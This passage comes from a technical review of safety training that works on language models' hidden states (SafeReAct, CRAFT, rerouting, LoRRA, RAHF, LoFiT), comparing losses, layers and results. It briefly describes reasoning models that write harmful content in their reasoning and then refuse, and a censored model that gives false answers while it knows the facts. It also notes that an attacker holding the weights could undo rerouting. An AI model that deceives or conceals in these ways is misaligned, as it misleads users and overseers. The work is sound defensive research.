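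These two models also may not have had an original safety mechanism to mask. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) traces them to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which have no documented safety training, and Li and colleagues themselves write that the R1-distilled models did not start from aligned models. The models may instead have learned to refuse from ordinary pretraining text or from DeepSeek-R1's answers. SafeReAct can work either way, since it only needs a safer state to exist.

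Other studies support the more modest claim that reasoning models still represent refusal internally. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a linear probe to predict refusals from hidden states. In many poorly aligned reasoning models, the refusal score stayed high through most of the thinking and dropped sharply just before the answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that hidden states at the start of the thinking strongly predict whether the model will refuse, and that later thinking often changes little. If so, training on the prompt alone could be enough to change the answer.

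### Where the target comes from

SafeReAct's target comes from the pruned copy of the model. The copy reads a harmful prompt followed by a safe suffix, "Remember you should not generate any harmful or misleading content." Its hidden states at the target layers become the target g. The model in training reads the same prompt without the suffix, which gives h′, and the loss is

Alignment loss = Σ ‖ h′(prompt) − g(prompt + suffix) ‖

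The sum runs over the target layers. The usual retain loss keeps the hidden states on ordinary reasoning text close to those of the frozen, unpruned model. The loss weights follow the same schedule as in representation rerouting, so training starts with the alignment loss alone and ends with the two losses weighted equally. The overall multiplier α is again 10.

The suffix comes after the prompt, and each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the suffix cannot change the hidden states of the prompt's tokens. It can affect the target only at later positions, such as the markers that open the model's turn. The formula does not specify how to match positions in two texts of different lengths, so it is hard to tell how much the suffix contributes. The paper also has no experiment that produces the target with only pruning or only the suffix.

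Suppose the frozen model's hidden state for a harmful prompt is (4, 1), and the pruned copy's is (1, 3). The three kinds of target would then be:

| Method | Where training moves the hidden state |
|---|---|
| LoRRA, with contrast vector (−0.2, 0.2) and α = 5 | (3, 2) |
| Rerouting | Any state at a right angle to (4, 1), such as (−1, 4) or (1, −4) |
| SafeReAct | (1, 3) |

SafeReAct's target is a state that a lightly pruned copy of the model produces for the same prompt, and that copy usually answers safely. LoRRA extrapolates along a difference between states, possibly to one that no prompt would produce, and rerouting specifies only which direction the state should move away from. The disadvantage of SafeReAct's target is that it contains everything pruning changed, including any damage to the copy's reasoning, whereas a contrast vector subtracts whatever its two conditions share. Such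 damage may matter little on harmful prompts, because refusing takes little reasoning, and the retain loss protects the model's behaviour on other prompts.

A model's own states can also serve as the target without pruning. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained a model's hidden states on a prompt with a jailbreak or misleading hint to match the original model's states on the same prompt without it. This requires a model that already responds well to the plain prompt. R1-8B often complies with plain harmful requests, so its target states have to come from something other than the plain prompt.

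### Data, compute and results

SafeReAct needs harmful prompts but no written refusals. Wang, one of the researchers, presents this as the method's key difference from other repairs in the talk *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*. The prompts came from HarmBench, and the retain text for reasoning models came from LIMO, a set of about 1,000 long worked solutions. Li and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters for 300 steps with a batch size of 16, using every fifth layer as a target. All experiments ran on a single A100 GPU.

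They compared SafeReAct with rerouting and SafeChain. SafeChain fine-tunes a model with an output loss on more than 50,000 harmful prompts paired with safe, reasoned answers, and took over ten times the resources to train. The safety columns give the share of answers that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labelled harmful. The last two columns give accuracy in mathematics. OpenThinker-7B is another reasoning model, and R1-14B is a larger R1 model built on Qwen.

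| Model | Method | JailbreakBench | AdvBench | XSTest | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | Original | 33% | 29% | 8% | 88% | 81% |
| | Rerouting | 2% | 5% | 16% | 85% | 79% |
| | SafeChain | 27% | 8% | 9% | 63% | 66% |
| | SafeReAct | 0% | 1% | 2% | 87% | 80% |
| R1-7B | Original | 45% | 29% | 27% | 92% | 83% |
| | Rerouting | 47% | 40% | 12% | 92% | 82% |
| | SafeChain | 8% | 5% | 7% | 71% | 70% |
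| | SafeReAct | 1% | 0% | 5% | 91% | 81% |
| OpenThinker-7B | Original | 43% | 28% | 19% | 93% | 78% |
| | Rerouting | 41% | 27% | 20% | 85% | 73% |
| | SafeChain | 9% | 8% | 10% | 79% | 69% |
| | SafeReAct | 0% | 0% | 4% | 91% | 76% |
| R1-14B | Original | 23% | 21% | 8% | 94% | 85% |
| | Rerouting | 17% | 20% | 4% | 86% | 82% |
| | SafeChain | 7% | 7% | 5% | 81% | 75% |
| | SafeReAct | 0% | 1% | 2% | 94% | 84% |

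SafeReAct nearly eliminated harmful answers on the first two tests and lowered mathematics scores by at most two points. On XSTest, the rate of harmful answers fell by about three quarters or more in every model. XSTest is the most independent of the three safety tests because it was not used in the pruning. OpenThinker-7B best supports the idea that SafeReAct restores lost safety, since it started from a model with safety training.

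The baselines could probably have performed better. Rerouting barely changed JailbreakBench results on R1-7B and OpenThinker-7B, although *X-Boundary* had found it effective on an ordinary Qwen model. Li and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen-based reasoning models write very differently from the answers in rerouting's training set. But they also gave rerouting SafeReAct's adapter settings and target layers, which may not suit it.

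*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) fine-tunes adapters on plain refusals and reports reasoning close to the original model's, with safety on par with full fine-tuning. SafeChain's large drop in mathematics performance therefore doesn't show that output losses must damage reasoning. Li and colleagues did not include this low-compute alternative in their comparison.

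They report no error bars, but their test of different α values gives a rough idea of the noise. On R1-7B, GSM8K accuracy was 88%, 86%, 91% and 87% for α = 2, 5, 10 and 20. Since α multiplies both losses, it only scales the total, and the Adam optimizer they used largely cancels such scaling. Much of this five-point spread is therefore probably due to chance, and the 91% in the main table is the highest of the four. The true drop in reasoning accuracy may be a few points larger than the table shows. Harmful answers on JailbreakBench stayed at 0% or 1% for all four values.

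SafeReAct also worked on models specialised in other fields and on larger reasoning models:

| Model | JailbreakBench, before and after | Score in its field, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-UltraMedical | 66%, 6% | 77%, 74% (MedQA) |
| Finance-Llama3.1-8B | 47%, 3% | Not reported |
| QwQ-32B | 23%, 2% | Not reported |
| R1-32B | 27%, 3% | Not reported |

### What the tests leave out

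All these tests use plain harmful requests. Li and colleagues did not try PAIR, GCG or other jailbreak attacks on the repaired models, or test whether further fine-tuning would hide the refusals again. One limitation they list is that they tested no models above 32 billion parameters.

Testing a defence only on direct requests can make it look better than it is. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two other safety-trained versions of R1-7B. Both were safe on every direct request, but less reliable when they had to infer a harmful goal from fragments of a long text. They also refused 41.2% and 36.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% for the original model.

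SafeReAct seems to avoid such a rise in unnecessary refusals. Across four models, the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts rose by zero to two points. However, Li and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, which would miss garbled answers and unusually worded refusals.

### Rewarding safe states during reasoning

A reasoning model can write harmful material in its chain of thought and then refuse the request. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the strongest other work on hidden states in reasoning models, addresses this problem with CRAFT, a method that combines a contrastive loss with reinforcement learning.

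CRAFT takes the hidden state of the last reasoning token and uses a small network to turn it into a vector z of length 1. The contrastive stage gives safe, unsafe and borderline reasoning separate regions, each with its own centre, and trains a scorer to estimate from z how safe the reasoning is. The reinforcement learning stage then adds up three weighted rewards:

- The hidden-state reward is higher when z is close to the safe and borderline centres and far from the unsafe one.
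- The text reward is higher when a judge rates the final answer as safe.
- The consistency reward is 1 − |p − q|, where p is the safety score from z and q is the judge's score for the answer.

If the answer scores 0.95 but the hidden state scores only 0.2, the consistency reward is 0.25. If both score 0.95, it is 1. Although this reward depends on hidden states, the reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, changes the model through its token probabilities, making responses with above-average rewards more probable. SafeReAct's gradient instead comes directly from the distance between hidden states.

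Luo and colleagues trained on 2,500 harmful prompts, along with harmless ones to limit unnecessary refusals. They tested R1-8B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking on JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, using StrongREJECT's requests both with and without two jailbreak attacks, one of which was PAIR. CRAFT reduced harmful content in the reasoning by 82% on average and the harmfulness of final answers by 90%. Under two further attacks, GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN, the reductions were 72% and 86%. This is broader evidence of robustness than exists for SafeReAct.

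An ablation on Qwen3-4B-Thinking shows how much the hidden states contributed. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are averaged over reasoning and answers on both benchmarks. Lower scores mean safer output.

| Version | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.524 |
| Text reward only | 0.423 |
| Without consistency reward | 0.371 |
| Without hidden-state reward | 0.353 |
| Without text reward | 0.279 |
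| Full CRAFT | 0.099 |

The text reward alone achieved about a quarter of the full reduction. But it scored only the final answer, so this version had no reward for safe reasoning. A fairer control would have a judge read the chain of thought too, still without using hidden states. The text reward also used the StrongREJECT score, which was the test measure for final answers, so the final-answer results may be somewhat inflated. GPT-4o judged the reasoning separately.

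Average accuracy on mathematics and coding rose from 43.7% to 48.1% on R1-8B and from 56.9% to 60.2% on Qwen. Luo and colleagues attribute such gains to training on good reasoning text. The increase in R1-8B's MATH-500 score from 91.8% to 98.9% after safety training is still surprising and needs replication.

They also give a proof that, under certain assumptions, training cannot settle on a model whose answers look safe while its hidden states look unsafe. One assumption is that small changes to the hidden state can leave the output unchanged. If so, a model could also earn some of the consistency reward by adjusting its hidden state without writing safer reasoning. The proof guarantees that the safety scores for the answers and hidden states roughly agree, but only the experiments show that the reasoning became less harmful.

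Hidden states can also help prevent the damage. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) found that training models to answer questions with a search tool made their search queries more harmful under attack. The researchers penalized queries whose hidden states, read from a frozen copy of the original model, pointed in a harmful direction. This kept the queries about as safe as the original model's, with little loss of accuracy.

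## Choosing targets, distances, layers and strength

The table compares the main settings of the methods.

| Method | Target | Distance | Layers | Tokens | Retain term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRRA (7B) | Frozen model's state plus 5 × contrast vector | L2 | Adapters in 10 to 18 | Answer | None |
| Representation tuning | One honesty vector | Cosine, later with cross-entropy | 14 in the first version | – | None |
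| RAHF | Frozen model's state plus 5 × contrast vector, after preference training | L2 | Every second layer, 10 to 20 | Answer (Dual: first 64 tokens) | None |
| Rerouting | Any state at a right angle to the frozen model's | Cosine, cut off at zero | 10 and 20 | Request and answer | L2 on ordinary text |
| Targeted LAT | No target state (a written refusal) | Output loss | Perturbs embeddings, 8, 16, 24 and 30 | Perturbs the request | Output loss on harmless requests |
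| SafeReAct | Pruned copy's state | L2 | Every fifth layer | Harmful prompt | L2 on ordinary text |

Some rows have similar settings because one method was based on another, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the settings are good. Liu and colleagues took RAHF's layers and its α of 5 from LoRRA, and Li and colleagues modelled SafeReAct's training on rerouting. Experiments that change one setting and hold the others fixed give better evidence, but there are few of them.

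### Specific targets and random ones

A hidden state in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 holds 4,096 numbers. LoRRA, RAHF and SafeReAct set a target for each number. Rerouting requires only that the state's dot product with the old state be zero, which leaves 4,095 dimensions free. This constraint is enough to disrupt an answer, but a loss for honesty needs a more specific target.

A specific target is only useful if reaching it changes behaviour. As Li and colleagues trained one of their reasoning models, its hidden states grew more similar to the pruned copy's and its rate of harmful answers fell. This is expected if the target works, but two quantities that both change steadily during training will correlate whether or not one causes the other.

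Random targets are an intermediate case. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which Sheshadri and colleagues combined with LAT, pulls every hidden state on dangerous text toward the same random vector, multiplied by a large constant. Later layers then receive a state unrelated to the text, so they can't use it to produce the dangerous knowledge. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so a state that reached RMU's target would nearly satisfy rerouting's condition as well. Unlike rerouting, RMU also sets the state's direction and length.

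Zou and colleagues compared these targets in their work on rerouting. They found that RMU's constant needed a lot of tuning, so they also tried a version without it. This version scales both vectors to length 1 before measuring the distance and draws a new random vector at every step. The table gives the average success rate of six attacks and the score on MT-Bench conversations.

| Target | Llama 3, attacks | Llama 3, MT-Bench | Mistral, attacks | Mistral, MT-Bench |
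|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random vector (RMU) | Did not converge | – | 2.8% | 7.1 |
| New random vector each step, centred on zero | Did not converge | – | – | – |
| New random vector each step, all entries positive | 9.7% | 8.0 | 6.1% | – |
| Right angle to the original (rerouting) | 2.5% | 8.0 | 7.0% | 7.5 |

Training failed with centred random vectors but worked with positive ones, probably because centred vectors from different steps point in unrelated directions, so the updates toward them cancel out. Positive vectors all point in broadly similar directions. If their entries are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, for example, any two have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The target therefore stays mostly the same from step to step, and training can make progress toward it.

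On Llama 3, the orthogonal target was clearly the best. On Mistral it was the least robust of the three, and well under half as many attacks succeeded against RMU. But RMU lowered Mistral's MT-Bench score by 0.5 points from 7.6, compared with 0.1 for rerouting with the orthogonal target. These results support Zou and colleagues' preference for the orthogonal loss, but they don't show that it gives the most protection. RMU might have converged on Llama 3 with a different constant. MT-Bench may also be a poor measure of how much each target degrades a model, since it later missed most of the garbled answers that Wertheizer and colleagues found in rerouted models.

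Zou and colleagues suggest two other targets for future work: a direction linked with refusal, and the embedding of the end-of-text token. These targets might make rerouted models refuse or stop cleanly instead of producing nonsense.

### What cosine leaves free

A cosine loss constrains only the direction of a hidden state, while an L2 loss also constrains its length. For example, if the frozen state is h = (3, 4), the states (4, −3) and (40, −30) are both at a right angle to it, so both have a cosine of 0 and a rerouting loss of 0, even though the second is ten times as long as the first. An L2 loss with the target (4, −3) would be 0 for the first and 45 for the second.

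This freedom probably helps to explain why hidden states often grew much longer after rerouting. A transformer's layers add to the hidden state, so the old state is still present unless something subtracts it. Subtracting it exactly would require a different correction for every token. It is easier for an adapter to add one large vector that swamps whatever was there. If the added vector is at a right angle to (3, 4), the results are:

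| Added vector | New hidden state | Length | Cosine with (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| (4, −3) | (7, 1) | 7.1 | 0.71 |
| (12, −9) | (15, −5) | 15.8 | 0.32 |
| (40, −30) | (43, −26) | 50.2 | 0.10 |

In every row, the new state still contains all of (3, 4). The cosine falls only because the rest of the vector grows.

The gradient also tends to lengthen h′. Changing the length of h′ doesn't change its cosine with h, so the gradient with respect to h′ is always at a right angle to h′. If h′ is (5, 0), a downhill step moves it to something like (5, −1), which has length 5.1. Real training updates weights that all tokens share, so h′ may not lengthen for every token. The effect is also too small to produce a tenfold increase by itself.

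The measurements fit this account reasonably well. When Zou and colleagues gave rerouted models the opening of an answer about making a bomb, the norms grew sharply at layer 20 but not significantly at layer 10, even though both are target layers. By layer 20, the adapters in all the earlier layers could have added to the state. No published experiment seems to have tested this account directly, for example by penalizing large norms during rerouting.

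The longer states may be a weakness. If they are still the old states plus a large vector, an attacker with the weights could look for that vector and subtract it.

The choice between a distance and its square matters less, but it affects which tokens dominate. Plain L2 distance, as in LoRRA, pulls every token toward its target equally hard, however far away it is, while squared distance pulls twice as hard on a token twice as far away. Liu and colleagues describe RAHF's loss as mean squared error but print the formula without the square, so it is unclear which they used. SafeReAct uses the Frobenius norm, which treats all the tokens of a text as one long vector. If two tokens are 3 and 4 away from their targets, this gives a loss of 5, whereas adding their distances would give 7.

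### Holding part of a hidden state in place

LoRRA and RAHF have no retain loss, but their targets start from the frozen model's state, which limits how far the model can drift on the training text. Rerouting puts almost no limit on where harmful states end up, so it depends much more on a separate retain loss for ordinary text. That loss usually penalizes all drift equally, including changes unrelated to safety.

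Recent methods penalize only some of the drift. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on reasoning text, which made them more willing to fulfil harmful requests. To prevent this, they added a penalty to the ordinary output loss:

Loss = cross-entropy + γ × average of ( (h′ − h) · s )²

The average runs over the target layers. The vector s is a direction of length 1 that separates refusing from complying, computed as the mean difference between hidden states for the two kinds of answer to 520 harmful prompts. With s = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), three equally long shifts have very different penalties:

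| h′ | L2 distance from h | 1 − cosine | Squared shift along s |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| (3, 9) | 5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| (8, 4) | 5 | 0.11 | 25 |

The penalty restricts movement along only one direction, so the model can still learn to reason. Zhu and colleagues compute the penalty on the reasoning examples, so the training itself needs no harmful text. However, the method depends on s capturing the relevant behavior. All 520 refusals had the same wording, so s may partly represent that wording, and the penalty does not limit harmful drift in any other direction. *RefusalGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to a subspace, which can include several directions, and penalizes only the part of an update within it.

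### Which tokens enter the loss

LoRRA and RAHF leave everything before the answer out of the loss, because the texts they compare match word for word only from that point. Training may still change how the model processes the question, because the adapter applies to every token and the answer's hidden states depend on the question's through attention. LoRRA's loss has no term that limits this change.

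Rerouting compares two models on the same text, so every token has a counterpart and the loss needs no mask. Zou and colleagues apply the loss to the user's text as well as the answer because this made the model more robust. For models that process images, they apply it to all tokens after the image.

The loss can also cover too many tokens. The contrast fades late in the answers, which RAHF's Dual form cuts off at 64 tokens, and a multiplier of 5 may then mostly enlarge noise. SafeReAct uses no answers at all. This avoids writing safe answers in a reasoning model's style, which Li and colleagues consider difficult, but it doesn't directly train the hidden states that occur after the model has begun to comply.

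### Early, middle and late layers

Liu and colleagues trained RAHF on three ranges of layers in the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, using every second layer in each range. The table gives the share of AlpacaEval comparisons each model won.

| Target layers | SCIT | Dual |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 12 | 62.4% | 58.3% |
| 10 to 20 | 87.4% | 87.0% |
| 20 to 30 | 76.3% | 26.9% |

The middle layers were much better, by far more than the sampling error. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers won 73.5%, more than Dual did in the other ranges. Liu and colleagues explain that early layers do not yet represent the whole text, while late layers are specialised for predicting the next token. They attribute Dual's collapse in the late layers partly to its use of two separately trained models, whose states differ more in those layers.

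They also point out that differences between hidden states grow with depth, which makes the late-layer result harder to interpret. All three runs used α = 5. If a contrast vector were 4% as long as the hidden state at layer 14 and 15% at layer 26, this α would give pushes of 20% and 75% of the hidden state's length. The late layers may therefore have failed because the push was too strong, and a smaller α might have recovered much of the lost performance. A fair comparison would tune α separately for each range of layers.

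Other work also favours the middle layers. Wehner and colleagues report that many concepts are easiest to steer there. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* also found an advantage for the middle layers when training adapters on written refusals with an ordinary output loss, so the advantage isn't specific to losses on hidden states. In that study, rank-1 adapters were enough for the best trade-off between safety and reasoning, which suggests that the change a model needs to refuse is quite simple.

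"Middle" does not mean the same layer in every model. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025), which uses hidden states to remove risky examples from training data, measured which layer was most sensitive to safety in six models:

| Model | Most sensitive layer |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 | 13 |
| Mistral v0.2 | 16 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 18 |
| Phi-3-mini | 21 |
| Qwen 2 | 25 |

Rerouting's standard recipe puts adapters only in layers 0 to 20, so the most sensitive layer of Qwen 2 would not get one. These results are a good reason not to copy layer numbers from one model to another, although the best layer for detecting a difference is not necessarily the best one to train.

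### Choosing layers by measurement

Some recent methods choose layers by a stated rule. *MMAligner* (2026), a method for models that take images, computes the average cosine similarity between safe and unsafe text inputs at each layer and targets the layer where this similarity is lowest. It then trains the model to treat unsafe inputs with images the same way at that layer.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) also measures how well each layer separates harmful from harmless prompts, but uses the result to choose which layers get adapters. The loss uses the hidden states of the final layer. Layer selection excludes harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses, because their hidden states are already misplaced and would make the separation less clear.

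Both rules are meant to find layers that represent harmfulness. Zhu and colleagues instead looked for layers where fine-tuning had damaged safety in particular. They compared each layer before and after fine-tuning with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that equals 1 when two sets of hidden states have the same arrangement. In layer 23 of the 3-billion-parameter model, the score dropped by 0.181 on harmful prompts and 0.080 on harmless ones, a ratio of about 2.3. A ratio above 1 means the layer changed more on harmful prompts.

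Applying the rule takes some judgement. Several early layers of the 3B model also had ratios around 2, but Zhu and colleagues dismissed them because the changes themselves were tiny. The rule also requires training the model twice, once without the penalty to find the damage and once with it.

They then tried different sets of penalized layers and measured how many of 300 harmful requests each model fulfilled.

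| Model | Penalized layers | Requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | Before fine-tuning | 10.0% |
| | None | 20.3% |
| | 20 and 21 | 14.3% |
| | 20 to 26 (highest ratios) | 18.7% |
| | 19 to 32 (ratios above 1) | 10.0% |
| 7B | Before fine-tuning | 13.3% |
| | None | 25.3% |
| | 15 to 19 (highest ratios) | 11.3% |
| | 15 to 23 (some ratios below 1) | 19.3% |

In the 3B model, penalizing layers 20 to 26 nearly eliminated the drift in those layers, but the later layers drifted as much as before. Zhu and colleagues call this displacement compensation. With only two layers penalized, the average drift in the next five became 2.8 times as large. This is a concern for any loss on a few target layers, because a model can meet the target in those layers and keep its old behaviour by changing others.

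The evidence that the ratio picks the right layers is weaker, because the 8-point difference in the 7B model that is supposed to show the harm of penalizing too many layers may be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues also varied the penalty weight γ in the 3B model, with layers 19 to 32 penalized. As γ rose from 0.01 to 5, the share of requests fulfilled was 7.7%, 10.3%, 18.0%, 10.0%, 9.3% and 13.3%. There is no obvious reason for a weight of 0.1 to do so much worse than both 0.05 and 0.5, so much of this variation is probably chance. The jump from 10.3% to 18.0% is about as large as the difference in the 7B model.

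The 3B model's refusals were also worse than they appear in the table. With layers 19 to 32 penalized, 181 of the 270 answers counted as refusals were repetitive loops of reasoning, and 56 of those contained some harmful content. Counting these 56 as harmful would raise the rate of harmful answers from 10.0% to 28.7%. The same correction gives 26.3% for layers 20 to 26 and 18.3% for layers 20 and 21, so penalizing layers 19 to 32 goes from the best of the three settings to the worst. However, it restored the model's score on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, to 69.6%, while penalizing only layers 20 and 21 reduced the score to 46.0%.

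### How strong the push should be

The symbol α has two meanings in this literature. In LoRRA and RAHF, it multiplies the contrast vector and so determines how far away the target is. In rerouting and SafeReAct, it multiplies the whole loss and does not change the target.

Liu and colleagues tested three values of the first kind:

| α | SCIT, AlpacaEval | SCIT, TruthfulQA | Dual, AlpacaEval | Dual, TruthfulQA | Dual, GSM8K |
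|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | 45.8% | 73.7% | 49.2% | 16.4% |
| 5 | 87.4% | 52.3% | 87.0% | 52.1% | 15.2% |
| 10 | 67.5% | 54.0% | 70.7% | 53.3% | 9.3% |

At α = 1, Dual did no better on AlpacaEval than ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers. Its advantage came only from pushes larger than the measured difference. At α = 10, both forms lost at least most of that advantage, and Dual's accuracy in school mathematics (GSM8K) also fell sharply. Liu and colleagues conclude that too large a push disrupts the model's original representations and makes it worse at writing.

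TruthfulQA did not show this. Both forms scored slightly higher at α = 10 than at α = 5, and SCIT's average over all six benchmarks also rose, from 57.3% to 57.7%, while its AlpacaEval win rate fell by almost 20 points. On TruthfulQA, the model only has to assign probabilities to answers written by someone else, so its own writing can deteriorate without affecting the score. Choosing the strength by this test would therefore select the model that writes worse. The same risk applies to LoRRA, whose checkpoints Zou and colleagues chose by accuracy on multiple-choice science questions.

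The sweep also tested only three values, which is too few to locate the best strength. It could be anywhere between 1 and 10 and probably depends on the model, the layers and the length of the contrast vectors.

The second kind of α matters less, as the results for R1-7B suggested. On R1-8B, raising it from 2 to 20 kept harmful answers at 0% and mathematics accuracy between 84% and 87%. Li and colleagues recommend choosing this α by the model's usefulness on a separate evaluation set, but the ratio between the safety loss and the retain loss is probably the more important setting.

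A loss can also limit the strength directly. *MMAligner* sets a hard lower bound and a soft upper bound on how far an unsafe input's hidden state moves into the region linked with refusal. With bounds of 2 and 4, for example, the loss would require a state at 1 to move up, let a state at 3 stay where it is, and gently pull a state at 6 back. The probe-based honesty loss has a bound on only one side, so it would not pull back the state at 6.

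## How these losses differ from training on outputs

These methods differ in what training changes and in where the loss is computed, and comparisons between them often conflate the two. Training can change the model's weights or a set of edits that the model applies to its hidden states as it runs. Either kind of training can use a loss computed from the hidden states or from the output, so there are four combinations.

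| What changes | Loss on hidden states | Loss on outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | LoRRA, RAHF's adapter stage, rerouting, SafeReAct | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, SafeChain, LAT |
| Hidden states at run time | Mean-difference steering vectors | ReFT, LoFiT |

Steering vectors belong in the lower left cell even though nobody trains them. A steering vector is the average of a set of differences between hidden states. That average is the vector with the smallest total squared distance to those differences, so computing it minimizes a simple hidden-state loss in one step.

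LAT is in the right-hand column because its loss depends only on the text, even though its adversary alters hidden states. Some methods combine features of both columns. The later version of representation tuning adds the two kinds of loss, and CRAFT computes a reward from hidden states but updates the model through its token probabilities.

### Output losses on edited hidden states

The methods in the lower right cell are easy to misplace. Wu, Arora and colleagues, in *ReFT*, call their method representation finetuning, but it has no loss on representations. It freezes the model's weights and learns an edit to the hidden state h at certain layers and tokens:

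new h = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R are a few directions at right angles to one another, and the edit changes h only along those directions. Suppose h is (3, 4), R is the single row (1, 0), and Wh + b comes to 5. Then Rh is 3, so the edit adds 2 to the first number and gives (5, 4). Nobody chose 5 as a target. Training fits R, W and b using cross-entropy on the answer's tokens, and it arrived at 5 because that value made the right tokens more probable.

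On eight commonsense tests, this method averaged 80.2% with the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, while LoRA averaged 74.7% and trained about 27 times as many parameters. The tests don't cover honesty or harmlessness.

*LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) applied a similar idea to truthfulness. An attention block has many heads that work in parallel, each with its own output vector. LoFiT first learns to scale the heads' outputs up or down and selects the heads whose scaling changed most. It then discards the scaling and, for each selected head, learns one vector to add to that head's output at every token of every input.

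For TruthfulQA, Yin and colleagues trained these vectors with DPO on pairs of true and false answers. They trained on data from one half of the benchmark and tested on the other half, then swapped the halves. The table gives MC1 accuracy with about 3% of the heads selected. Inference-time intervention (ITI) also adds vectors to selected heads, but its vectors are the difference between hidden states for truthful and untruthful answers. The next column shows results for steering with vectors from contrasting prompts, following Zou and colleagues.

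| Model | Original | ITI | Contrast steering | LoFiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 31.5% | 29.7% | 38.5% | 60.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 28.4% | 33.4% | 46.8% | 58.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.1% | 32.7% | 43.7% | 56.7% |

A version of LoFiT that used ITI's rule for choosing heads scored 57.1% on Llama 2 7B, against 33.4% for ITI itself. Both add fixed vectors to the same number of heads, so most of the 24-point gap probably comes from learning the vectors with an output loss.

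The choice of which parameters to train mattered much less. On Llama 2 7B, LoFiT scored 56.3% with 10% of the heads selected, and an ordinary LoRA adapter scored 52.6%. On the other two models, their scores were within a percentage point, although LoRA trained hundreds of times as many parameters.

Output losses did better in these results, but the test suits them. DPO raises the probability of true answers relative to false ones, which is almost exactly what MC1 measures, and models could also learn the wording that distinguishes TruthfulQA's true answers from the half used for training. The gap was smaller when the models wrote their own answers. GPT-4 judged 67.2% of LoFiT's answers on Llama 2 7B to be true, compared with 52.3% for ITI and 35.7% for the original model.

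On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, LoFiT raised MC1 from 33.7% to 54.5%. LoRRA's gain on that model was about half as large, but LoRRA was not trained on TruthfulQA questions and used labels only to choose a checkpoint. LoFiT left scores on two trivia tests and MMLU about the same or slightly higher, so the training did little damage but also barely improved factual accuracy elsewhere.

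### What the gradient reaches

In a model with 32 layers, a loss on the hidden state h after layer 20 gives no gradient to the later layers, whereas an output loss reaches every layer. For the next token, the output loss has this gradient with respect to h:

Jᵀ(p − y)

J is the rate at which the token scores change with h, p is the model's probabilities, and y is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. This gradient passes back through layers 21 to 32 even if their weights are frozen, so ReFT and LoFiT can learn an edit in the middle of a frozen model.

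The gradients of a hidden-state loss and an output loss can point in quite different directions. Suppose the hidden state is (a, b), later layers ignore b and give the correct token a probability of σ(a), and the hidden-state loss has the target (4, 4).

| Hidden state | Probability of correct token | Downhill direction, output loss | Downhill direction, L2 loss on hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
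| (2, 1) | 0.88 | (0.12, 0) | (0.55, 0.83) |
| (4, 1) | 0.98 | (0.02, 0) | (0, 1) |

The output loss never changes b, because b has no effect on this token, and its gradient shrinks as the model becomes more certain of the answer. The hidden-state loss still moves b as strongly as before. This helps if b encodes something an attacker could use later, but does harm if b encodes something the model needs for other texts.

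A hidden-state target also provides far more detail than an output target. It has thousands of numbers per token and layer, while cross-entropy provides one correct token at each position and DPO provides one comparison per pair of answers. This may help explain how LoRRA could work with about a thousand texts. But the extra numbers come from the model's own hidden states, so they add no facts about the world. If the model is wrong about what is true, the target repeats the error, whereas a correct label in an output loss would contradict it.

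A hidden-state loss controls the text only indirectly. Suppose that, from a hidden state (a, b), later layers give a true answer with probability σ(a − b), and the target state is (4, 2), which gives 0.88. The states (5.5, 0.5) and (2.5, 3.5) are equally far from the target, so they have the same loss, but they give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.27. The loss guarantees the behaviour only if training gets very close to the target and the target itself produces the right text. Rerouting has no single target, so its loss can reach zero while the model writes nonsense.

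### Whether output training leaves harmful states reachable

Advocates of hidden-state losses often argue that these losses block the states that produce harmful text, while training on outputs stops the text but leaves an attacker able to trigger those states. This argument depends on several premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

There is good evidence that training can suppress text without removing the representations or knowledge behind it. DPO, for instance, leaves the internal vectors for toxic text in place. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found a similar pattern in Qwen3 models, which often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to be honest about unrelated topics, then asked it 90 questions about censored topics,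 ten times each. Its answers included 73% of the relevant facts, up from 26% before fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data contained none of these facts, so the model must have known them already. Qwen's developers have not disclosed how they trained the censorship, but if they used ordinary output losses, those losses hid the knowledge without erasing it.

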